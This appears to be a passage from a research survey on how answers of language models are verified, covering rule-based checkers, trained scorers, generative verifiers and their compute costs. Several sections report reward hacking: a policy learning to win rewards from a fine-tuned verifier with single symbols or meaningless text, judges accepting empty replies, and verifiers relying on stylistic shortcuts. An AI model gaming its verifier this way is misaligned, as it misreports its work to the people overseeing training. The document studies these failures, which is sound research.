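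*TinyV*'s verifier needs less compute because it checks only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labelled examples to answer "True" or "False". Adding it to the rule-based checker made reinforcement learning take about 6% longer. On a set of questions with hard-to-verify answers, the resulting policy scored 68.7%, compared with 58.6% with the rules alone. The average gain over four benchmarks was 2.6 points.

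In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) focused on difficult comparisons. They started with more than 1.3 million responses, discarded those on which several weaker models agreed, and had people label those still in dispute. On the resulting test set, their largest verifier had an F1 score of 94.8% on knowledge questions but only 80.8% on mathematics. Other models had the most trouble with answers that were sequences, where the verifier has to match each element in turn.

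Liu and colleagues also found cases where mathematical equivalence is the wrong test. If the task is to simplify an expression, an equivalent but unsimplified expression is wrong. The same problem arises in the factoring example, where the task is to write 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers. The response "8051" equals the reference answer, 83 × 97, so a symbolic comparison would accept it. To reject it, the verifier has to work out from the question what counts as an answer.

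Yan and colleagues built a harder version of their *VerifyBench* test set, on which even good judges do worse. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a judge that scored 95.2% on the standard set and 86.8% on the hard one, ahead of GPT-4o. Scores on the hard set also depend on the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues replaced their own instructions with those supplied with *VerifyBench*, keeping the same questions, reference answers and responses. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, fell from 78.5% to about 63%. CompassVerifier fell from 89.7% to 86.8%, and xVerify stopped following the instructions. A model whose verdict changes when its instructions are reworded is not simply working out whether two answers are the same.

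A different test set with the same name, *VerifyBench: A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Reasoning Verifiers Across Domains* (2025), has about 1,000 questions each from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It includes correct responses in varied wording and tests whether verifiers can interpret each subject's notation and units. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that specialised verifiers are more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer, though less than rules do.

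### Equations, sets and matrices

Most of the answers discussed so far have been numbers or short expressions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and found that rule-based checkers failed on these. In one case, the checker did not match the response to the reference answer because they wrote the same infinite product with different counting variables, *n* and *m*. In another, it treated −4*n*i and −4i*n* as different because the two answers wrote the imaginary unit differently.

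In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can always decide whether two formulas are equal, even if they contain only familiar functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Most answers to real questions are much easier to compare, but the comparison can still require a substitution or an identity that a student would have to think about.

To find out whether a model does better, Aggarwal and colleagues took 200 responses on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about equivalence, and kept the 168 on which two human judges agreed. o3 was right in 158 of them and Math-Verify in 10. These figures don't measure Math-Verify's usual accuracy, because the researchers selected only disagreements. But its reported precision and recall imply that 88 of its 158 errors were wrong answers it had accepted. The near-perfect precision that Huang and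 colleagues measured therefore doesn't seem to extend beyond the short answers that the rules were written for.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on two collections of problems, with rewards from three different verifiers. The answers in DeepScaleR are mostly numerical, while those in their own Principia Collection are all complex mathematical objects. The table shows the model's average score on a range of benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

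| Verifier giving the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (small trained model) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong general model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

For numerical answers, the choice of verifier hardly mattered. For mathematical objects, only the strong model worked as a verifier, and training with the small trained verifier left the policy worse than before. The small verifier had agreed with human judgements on about 83% of the 168 test cases, but its remaining errors were evidently enough to ruin the training, although the experiment doesn't show exactly how. All three verifiers could see the reference answers, so the difference must come from how well they could use them.

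### A policy can exploit a verifier that has the answer

Huang and colleagues trained a policy on DeepScaleR with a hybrid checker, in which a model reviews only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reviewer, the policy's average benchmark score reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone.

They then fine-tuned the reviewer to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, this raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But during reinforcement learning, the rewards it gave suddenly rose after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's marks for the policy's responses fell. The policy had learned to get rewards by replying with a single symbol or long meaningless text. The policy's best score was 55.6, barely higher than with rules alone. Training with the same verifier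 on the WebInstruct-Verified questions produced a policy that did slightly worse on a science benchmark than the untrained model.

The fine-tuned reviewer was a generative verifier. When the researchers replaced it with a version of xVerify, which writes no analysis, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in a response can steer a verifier's written analysis, and that a verifier that writes none is harder to steer this way. Zhao and colleagues also found that judges given the reference answer accepted replies with no content.

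Unlike rejecting 45° when the reference answer is π/4, these errors don't come from a lack of mathematical skill. Even the simplest text comparison would correctly reject a single symbol when the reference answer is "47". A verifier that accepts the symbol is not comparing the answers at all, even though its verdicts on ordinary responses make it look as if it is.

### When the reference answer is wrong

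A perfect matcher reproduces every error in the answer key. If the key for the divisibility problem listed "53", solution A would pass and the other three would fail. As the first section described, Zhai and colleagues and Epoch AI found many such errors in difficult benchmarks. Training data has them too. The models that Xu and colleagues used to review rejected responses found three questions with incorrect reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that deliberately used a model's supposedly wrong answers as bad training labels, but 16.4% of them were correct and had been marked wrong because the original reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

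Increasingly, models also write the reference answers. For the Principia Collection, GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and then answered each one eight times. If at least five of the eight answers were equivalent, that answer became the reference. Counting the votes requires judging which answers are equivalent, so the same model compared them in pairs. Its judgements were sometimes inconsistent. It could find the first answer equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The researchers added a procedure to resolve these conflicts and discarded about a third of the problems during filtering. A response that matches one of these reference answers agrees with what GPT-OSS-120B usually says, which is evidence that it is correct but not proof. Training on the collection improved scores on benchmarks from other sources, so most of the reference answers were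 probably good enough.

A verifier can detect a wrong reference answer only by doing some of the reasoning that the reference answer was meant to make unnecessary. Verifiers are usually not asked to do this. Huang and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o, "You do not need to answer the question itself." This is sensible if the reference answer is reliable, because a verifier that relies on its own solution instead will sometimes reject correct answers. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues let their verifier label a case "invalid", a category that includes questions with a faulty reference answer as well as responses that break off or repeat themselves.

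### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Some training methods keep the reference answer but drop the checker. VeriFree and RLPR are two of them. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece, so it is possible to calculate how likely it is to write any given answer. The policy first writes its working *z* for a question *q*. The training program then puts the reference answer *a* after the working, in place of the policy's own answer, and calculates

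reward = the probability that the policy gives to *a* after *q* and *z*,

or a closely related quantity, such as the average probability of the pieces that make up *a*. Working that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

This requires no extraction, comparison or second model. Developers can use it in subjects where nobody has written good matching rules. The reward also varies by degree, so reasoning that leads most of the way to the answer can receive some reward even if the policy would probably have made a mistake at the end.

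However, the method doesn't credit equivalent answers. Suppose the policy gives "47" a probability of 0.95 after the working in solution B. If the working in solution D leads it to write numbers as words, it might give "forty-seven" a probability of 0.75 and "47" only 0.2. D's reward would then be about a fifth of B's for the same mathematics. The problem is likely to be worse for long formulas, which have many equivalent forms, because the policy's probability is spread over all of them and the reward counts only the form in the answer key. Training depends on how responses to the same question compare with one another, so working whose notation resembles the key's will have an advantage over equally good working whose notation doesn't. Questions with several different correct answers have the same problem, since the reward favours the one in the key.

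### The same answer from different working

Comparing final answers, however accurately, can't distinguish solution C, whose errors cancel, from solution B. A reward based on probability doesn't help either, because the policy is very likely to write "47" after "34 + 20 − 7". Only a check that examines the steps could tell the two solutions apart.

A match can still be evidence that the working was sound, and the evidence is stronger when the answer is hard to reach by accident. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but also the easiest to get right without a sound derivation. Aggarwal and colleagues took mathematics and engineering questions with complex answers and removed the options. o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural without options to choose from, but in one case they examined, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards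 from the options, and without them it made false assumptions and reached a wrong answer. Unsound working is much less likely to produce exactly the right matrix or piecewise function than the right letter out of ten, so the answers that are hardest to check tend to be the best evidence of how the model reached them.

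## Can a verifier learn to score answers without reasoning?

When there is no reference answer, a system that has sampled several solutions still has to choose one. One low-compute way to do this is to train a discriminative verifier, which reads each solution once and outputs a score. The verifier has to do any work on the problem in a single pass through the network, but its training doesn't require it to do that work. It only has to predict labels, and anything that helps it do so will lower its training error.

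### How developers build one

Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern in 2021 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They worked in four steps:

1. Train a generator on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions less varied.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem, and label each one 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
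3. Train a second model to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. Use the second model's scores for best-of-N selection on new problems.

The first two steps rely on the reference answers in the training set, but the trained verifier doesn't need them. The generator learns from written solutions that end in those answers, and each sampled solution's label depends on whether it reaches the reference answer.

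The usual loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the binary cross-entropy

loss = −Σ [*z* ln *r* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *r*)],

where *z* is a solution's label, *r* is the probability of correctness that the verifier gives it, and the sum runs over all the solutions. Solution A, which forgets the overlap and gets 53, has the label 0. A score of 0.9 for it adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error (*r* − *z*)² instead and found that the choice made a negligible difference.

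Their verifier gave a score after every token (the short pieces in which a model reads and writes text). This was harder to learn than scoring only at the end, but worked better in the long run. They suggested that it encouraged the model to judge the reasoning throughout rather than just memorise the right final answers. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model answering alone. With small training sets the verifier didn't help, which they attributed to memorisation.

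### What the labels can teach

A verifier trained this way learns to predict the labels. If correct solutions in the training data tend to be longer, more confidently worded or closer to a familiar template, the verifier can lower its loss by learning those features. Training favors checking the mathematics only if that predicts the labels better and the network can learn to do it.

Suppose a verifier has learned only that solutions to counting problems are usually right if they subtract an overlap. Its score might be

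score = σ(−1 + 3*s*), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

where *s* is 1 if the solution subtracts something and 0 otherwise. Solution A gets 0.27, and B, C and D all get 0.88. Judged by final answers, this verifier is right about all four without having checked a single number. But it would also give 0.88 to "33 + 20 − 5 = 48". And it would give 0.27 to a correct solution of a slightly different problem, how many positive integers up to 100 end in 3 or 5. The answer there is simply 10 + 10 = 20, because no number ends in both. A verifier that had learned to reward fluent working with a clearly stated answer would do worse on the original problem, since it would score A and C as highly as B.

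The labels are also a problem, because B and C both get a 1. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some of their solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues measured how much this can matter for a small model trained with rewards for final answers. As they drew more samples per competition problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising. The share with at least one right answer reached by sound reasoning was much lower, and seemed to level off as the number of samples approached 64.

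Cobbe and colleagues thought their verifier might often be relying on "relatively coarse heuristics", because a verifier much smaller than the generator was still useful, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. But they also show a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and got a low score from the verifier, although a solution like that would have been labelled correct in training. They picked the example by hand, so it shows that a verifier can be stricter than its labels, but not how often this happens.

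### Hiding the question

Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing information that a real check would need. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid the question from several trained scorers, or replaced it with one from another problem, and used the scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The two Skywork scorers rate individual steps, and the researchers used the last step's rating. The Llama scorer rates whole solutions.

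| Scorer | No selection | Right question | Question hidden | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The Skywork scorers selected solutions almost as well without the question, and the Llama scorer kept about 70% of its benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it follows from the problem.

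That seems too strong. Solutions usually restate much of the problem, so a person could find many errors without seeing the question, for example by checking the statement "there are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100". The scorers also made some use of the question when they had it. In a related test on one of the Skywork scorers, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did. The Llama scorer's benefit vanished when it was given the wrong question, as we would expect from a real check, because none of the solutions answers that question. But the results suggest that these scorers get most of their information from the solution, so they may catch a slip in the working and still fail to notice that a solution correctly solves a misread problem.

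Cutting a solution down to its boxed answer changed the scores more than any other deletion. This fits the earlier premise that an answer alone gives little evidence that it is correct.

### A fact-checker that may not read the evidence

A similar experiment on fact-checking shows how hard it is to establish that a model uses a shortcut. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) used FEVER, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. They trained a small language model along with a classifier, a single layer that reads the model's internal states over a chosen stretch of text. A classifier that read the states over the claim was right 98% of the time, while one that read the states over the evidence was right only 44% of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan take this to mean that the first classifier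 exploits the claim's wording and doesn't process the evidence.

The paper's own control experiment casts doubt on this reading. It kept the claim fixed and swapped the evidence so that a different label became correct. The claim classifier switched to the new label in 96% of cases and kept the old one in about 2%, which it couldn't have done without using the evidence.

The order of the text is a more likely explanation. This kind of language model reads from left to right, and the evidence apparently comes first, so only the model's internal states over the claim can include information from both. A second experiment with GPT-2, an older pretrained model, supports a shortcut somewhat more strongly. Classifiers that could read the claim were about 84% accurate and were more likely to keep the original label after a swap. High accuracy alone couldn't have distinguished these cases, but the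 swap test can because it changes the correct verdict while leaving the suspected cue in place.

### Learning to check without learning to solve

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them, even if it is a kind of verifier that seems to need both skills. If verifiers had to learn to produce correct answers, training one would be as hard as training a solver.

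They compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit scorer adds a layer that turns the model's internal representation of the problem and response into a number, as in the verifiers above. An implicit scorer has no extra layer. Its score for a response *y* to a problem *x* is

score = β ln [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability that the model writes *y*, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. Raising a response's score makes the model more likely to write that response. It would be natural to think that an implicit scorer has to become a good solver before it can be a good verifier.

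Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to produce them. An implicit scorer can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If the original model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the trained model could be a perfect verifier and still solve the problem fewer than three times in a billion.

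They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in general. They trained a billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit scorer picked the right route in 99.3% of pairs and the explicit scorer in 98.0%. When the researchers had the implicit scorer's model generate routes itself, none were correct.

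So a model can learn to check answers it cannot find. But a Hamiltonian cycle is a certificate that can be checked just by confirming that each point is connected to the next, much as the factors 83 and 97 can be checked by multiplying them. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to check a bare answer such as "47", where checking means following or repeating the derivation.

### Meaning and wording

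Implicit scorers depend more on wording than explicit scorers do. Razin and colleagues analysed how training on one example changes the score of another response. For an explicit scorer, the change depends on how similar the two responses' internal representations are, and these tend to reflect meaning. For an implicit scorer, it also depends on whether the responses use the same tokens. Training an implicit scorer can lower the score of a response that means the same as a correct one but uses different words.

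In a simple test, researchers trained an explicit scorer and an implicit scorer to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit scorer was still perfect, but the implicit scorer was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The probability-based rewards in the previous section, which favoured "47" over "forty-seven", have a related weakness.

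The explicit scorer also handled new wording well in mathematics, but not new subjects. After training on pairs of mathematical solutions, it ranked 97% of new pairs correctly, and 99% of pairs from another mathematics benchmark with a different style. The implicit scorer fell from 97% to 52% on that benchmark. On general chat and code, both scorers were close to 50%, the same as guessing. This is partly to be expected, because a better chat response isn't simply a more correct one. Still, a scorer can be almost perfect on one kind of problem, and handle new wording, without learning anything that carries over to another kind.

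### A verifier with one layer

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, trained a small verifier on a language of matched brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. They first trained a six-layer model to generate strings of 32 brackets. It made few mistakes on ordinary strings, but more when they gave it unusual openings with many square brackets. They collected 441 strings that ended in a mistake and 441 correct ones, then trained the verifier, a single layer with 1,024 weights, to tell them apart. On strings it had not seen, the verifier was right 93% of the time on average.

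The researchers then let the verifier interrupt the generator. When the verifier detected a mistake, the program erased the last few brackets and tried again. On openings that had previously led to mistakes, the share of strings completed correctly rose from 33% to 92% with the best settings. On 10,000 new openings, the average number of failures fell from 462 to 200. When the generator was already avoiding unlikely brackets, the average fell only from 240 to 179.

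One layer can't match nested brackets by itself, but the verifier's input was the internal state of the generator, whose six layers had already processed the string. The verifier only had to read out information that was there. This also explains why Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results when they built the verifier from the generator rather than from the original pretrained model. A verifier that writes no reasoning may still depend on a lot of computation in the network underneath it, and it can read out only what that network has computed.

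Botta and colleagues repeated the experiment with CodeLlama, a model for programming, which had to write test cases for a simple function. A one-layer verifier raised the share of distinct, correct test cases from 66% to 71%. A verifier that gave random scores left it at 66%, so the benefit came from the trained verifier's scores, not from the extra attempts. Verifiers with more layers did no better.

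### Combining scores with votes

Hard competition problems require more than matching brackets, and there a cheap scorer is weak alone. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected solutions from ten models to each of 32,000 mathematics problems, checked the final answers with Math-Verify, and dropped problems where all ten were right or all ten wrong. That left 11,420 problems. Their loss compares solutions to the same problem. For each pair it includes

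−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the score of a correct solution and *r*₂ that of a wrong one. The loss falls as the correct solution moves further ahead. A second term keeps the scores from growing too large.

They compared several ways of choosing among sampled solutions. Imagine that six solutions to the divisibility problem get these scores:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
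| 53 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 47 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

A majority vote picks 53 because forgetting the overlap is a common mistake. Best-of-N picks 48 because the verifier gave one solution a score that was far too high. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, picks 47. A "pessimistic" variant takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty, which is larger when few solutions reach that answer.

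The accuracies below are in percent, with a 32-billion-parameter model generating 32 solutions per problem. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveBench Math is a mixed mathematics benchmark, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
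| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On mathematics, relying on the scorer alone worked less well than counting votes. Combining the two worked best in every test, even on science questions, which the scorer had never trained on. Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from the vote, which uses 32 attempts that the solver has already reasoned through. The scorer adds a little information about which attempts to trust.

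This verifier scored 32 solutions in 1.7 seconds on one processor, after the solver had spent about 24 minutes writing them. Montgomery and colleagues compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, which took 57 minutes to check the same solutions twice. With a fixed computing budget, a system that uses Heimdall therefore has to generate many fewer solutions, and no verifier can select a right answer that the solver never produced.

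On AIME 2025, the low-compute scorer with voting beat Heimdall at every budget below about 22.5 minutes per problem, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. It led by 15.3 percentage points at one budget and by 2.8 at a slightly larger one. Above the threshold, extra solutions helped little, and Heimdall did better. The threshold depends on the solver, the verifiers and the problems. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the pessimistic method's 2.5-point advantage over a plain vote is less than one problem.

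### What learning theory can guarantee

These experiments test verifiers on solutions much like those they were trained on. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study what can be proved about a verifier in this situation, and what happens when the solutions are unlike the training ones. In their simplest setting, problems and step-by-step solutions (called traces) come from a fixed distribution. Each training trace has a label identifying its first faulty step, if any. Such a label is more informative than one for the final answer, since it would mark solution C as faulty. The learner has a finite set *H* of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and chooses any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training traces.

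With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier will be wrong on at most a share ε of new traces, provided that the number of training traces is at least

(1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof is short. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of traces has at most a (1 − ε)^*m* chance of getting through *m* training traces without a mistake. Adding up these chances over all the candidates bounds the chance that any bad one survives. With a million candidates and both ε and δ set to 1%, about 1,840 traces are enough.

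This argument doesn't require the verifier to reason. It would apply equally to a candidate that used only style, as long as style predicted the labels in the distribution. It also doesn't explain why neural verifiers work as well as they do. If we count every setting of 1.5 billion 16-bit weights as a candidate, the formula gives a sample size of more than a trillion traces, while Montgomery and colleagues used about 114,000 solutions.

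The guarantee fails when the solver reacts to the verdicts. If the verifier rejects step 4, the solver will change step 4 and try again until something passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of faulty traces. If a solver submits 100 different faulty traces and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. The revised traces also no longer come from the original distribution, so even the 1% may not hold. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback can cause this distribution shift.

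They therefore define a stronger goal, which is that for most problems the verifier must reject every faulty trace, wherever it comes from. A verifier can learn to do this from about as many problems as before, but only under strong assumptions. The list of possible steps must be finite, each problem can have only a few traces that count as correct, and a "gold standard" reasoner must supply all of them. The learner then treats every departure from those traces as an error, so it may reject valid reasoning that the gold standard doesn't contain.

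A verifier this strong can come close to being a solver. Suppose each problem has one accepted trace and the verifier immediately rejects any departure from it. Someone who can't solve the problem can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for each later step. With 1,000 possible steps and a 20-step solution, this takes at most 20,000 checks. The method becomes impractical if the list of possible steps is enormous or if the verifier judges only complete solutions.

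If each problem has many correct traces and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to |*H*| instead of its logarithm. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) finds a similar gap for verifiers that learn from their mistakes. A verifier that is allowed both to accept faulty traces and to reject correct ones can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Its mistakes then grow only with the logarithm of |*H*|, which is on the order of 20 for a million candidates. A verifier that must never accept a faulty trace can make 999,999 mistakes in the worst case, all of them rejections of correct traces.

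### When a score is enough

Best-of-N selection puts some of the same pressure on a verifier as a solver that adapts to it, because it picks whichever solution the verifier scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

A score without written reasoning is therefore most useful for ranking a moderate number of solutions, particularly alongside a vote, when the solver and the problems are similar to those the verifier was trained on. An occasional false positive does limited harm in a vote because other solutions can outvote it. A score may also be enough on its own when the answer contains everything needed to check it, or when the network has already computed what the verifier needs to read out. It is a poor basis for accepting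 a single answer to an unfamiliar kind of problem, where no vote can correct a mistake. It is also a poor reward for a policy, because training will push the policy toward answers that score well whether or not they are correct.

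## Does a verifier that writes out its reasoning do better?

A generative verifier can write out its analysis of a solution before giving a verdict, while a discriminative verifier scores the solution in a single pass. Writing out the analysis usually makes the verdicts more accurate, but each one takes far more computation. The quality of the analysis depends on how developers trained the verifier, and the verdict can be correct even when the analysis is wrong.

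### From a written analysis to a score

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called GenRM. Its simplest version scores a solution without writing any analysis. A language model receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as the next word.

The fuller version, GenRM-CoT, is named after "chain of thought", the usual term for written reasoning. It works in four steps:

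1. The prompt contains the problem, the solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step."
2. The verifier writes an analysis *v* that goes through the solution one step at a time.
3. The program adds the yes-or-no question and records the probability of "Yes", which now depends on the analysis as well.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 to get *K* analyses, and averages the results:

score = (1/*K*) × Σ *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*ᵢ).

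Zhang and colleagues usually set *K* to 32. The analyses differ because the model samples its words at random, so a mistake in one may not appear in the others. Suppose three analyses of solution A give "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90, with the third so high because that analysis overlooks the missing subtraction. The average is 0.32, which still counts against the solution.

In one example, a word problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution overlooked the word "each" and gave the discounted price of the pair as $8. A discriminative verifier scored the solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT scored it 0.0015. In its written analysis, GenRM-CoT calculated $16 for that step and compared it with the solution's $8. Much of this checking consists of solving the problem again, with the proposed solution as a guide.

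### How much the analysis adds

In the math experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained small Google models from the Gemma family as verifiers on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The verifiers then chose among solutions from a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Best-of-N selection with GenRM-CoT raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the same verifiers on harder subjects that they had not been trained on.

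| Subject | One solution | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Verifiers achieved most of the improvement over a single solution without writing any analysis. Writing an analysis added 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects. On competition problems, GenRM-CoT needed 5 solutions to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32. The version of GenRM that writes no analysis was only about as good as a discriminative verifier or slightly better, so the benefit seems to come from the writing.

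These results are from 2024, and the models tested are weak by current standards. The comparison between the two kinds of verifier is still useful because both started from the same models and judged the same solutions.

### The cost of writing

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted the cost of *S* solutions with *V* analyses each as

cost = *S* × (1 + λ*V*),

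where one unit is the cost of writing a solution and λ is the length of an analysis relative to a solution. Their trained verifiers could write analyses twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. Checking one solution 32 times then brings its total cost to 65 units. For the same price, the system could have written 65 solutions and taken a majority vote.

The generative verifier seems better than majority voting when both are given the same number of solutions. On competition problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, it matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues counted the computation used to write the analyses, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as the vote to do equally well, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%. Extra votes stopped helping after about 128 solutions, so a system with computation left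 over may still do best to use it for checking. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%. These results fit the comparison in the previous section, in which a scorer that needs little computation, combined with a vote, beat a generative verifier except when a large amount of computation was available.

### Where the skill comes from

A language model doesn't automatically write good critiques. Developers have tried several training signals, which differ in what somebody has to know in advance.

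| Training signal | What the training encourages | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Written critiques | Reproducing each critique word for word | Critiques worth copying |
| The verdict alone | Agreeing with a label for the solution | Reference answers or expert marks |
| A graded critique | A right verdict with a critique that a second model approves | Expert marks for solutions and for critiques |
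| A better-informed self | Writing what the same model would write if it saw a correct solution | Reference solutions |

Zhang and colleagues used the first signal. They first had Gemini 1.0 Pro check solutions unaided and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. Many of these were poor, because a guess gives the right verdict half the time. The critiques improved when Gemini was also given a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution that had reached the right answer. The trained verifier was never given the reference solutions, but the critiques it was trained on depended on them. Verifiers trained on these critiques did significantly better than those trained on the unaided ones.

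### Rewarding the verdict alone

Shi and Jin (2025) trained Heimdall, the generative verifier in the previous section's comparison, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, whatever its analysis contained. A rule labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.

Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its analyses grew longer as training went on. Voting over 64 analyses raised accuracy to 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used those problems to choose which version of the model to keep, so the 96.0% that voting reached on AIME 2025 is the more reliable figure. The analyses included checks of whether each step followed from the last and whether a result satisfied the conditions in the problem. Human experts found that Heimdall also caught most of the errors in a sample of proofs, although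 it had trained only on problems with explicit final answers.

Shi and Jin dropped training problems for which the sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. On those, a verifier can earn its reward by judging how hard the problem looks, without reading the solution.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, show how well such shortcuts can work. They wrote a rule for a collection of model-written proofs that people had graded. The rule accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models were bad at geometry, and the ones that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with dashes.

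When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a verifier on verdicts from the same collection, its F1 score on proofs from recent competitions rose from 37% to 69%. They then tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions to each problem were right and half were wrong, so the verifier couldn't guess the verdict from the problem or the writer. Precision went from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, and recall fell from 67% to 17%. The verifier had become much stricter without getting noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to spot faults of style, such as missing justifications, and to set a better threshold. Heimdall's much better result may be due in large part to its filtered data and to labels that a program could assign reliably.

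A verifier can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Suppose it rejects solution A by claiming that there are 34 multiples of 3, not 33. The claim is false, but the verifier still receives the full reward because its verdict is correct. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes the same problem with image verifiers, which can get this kind of reward by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

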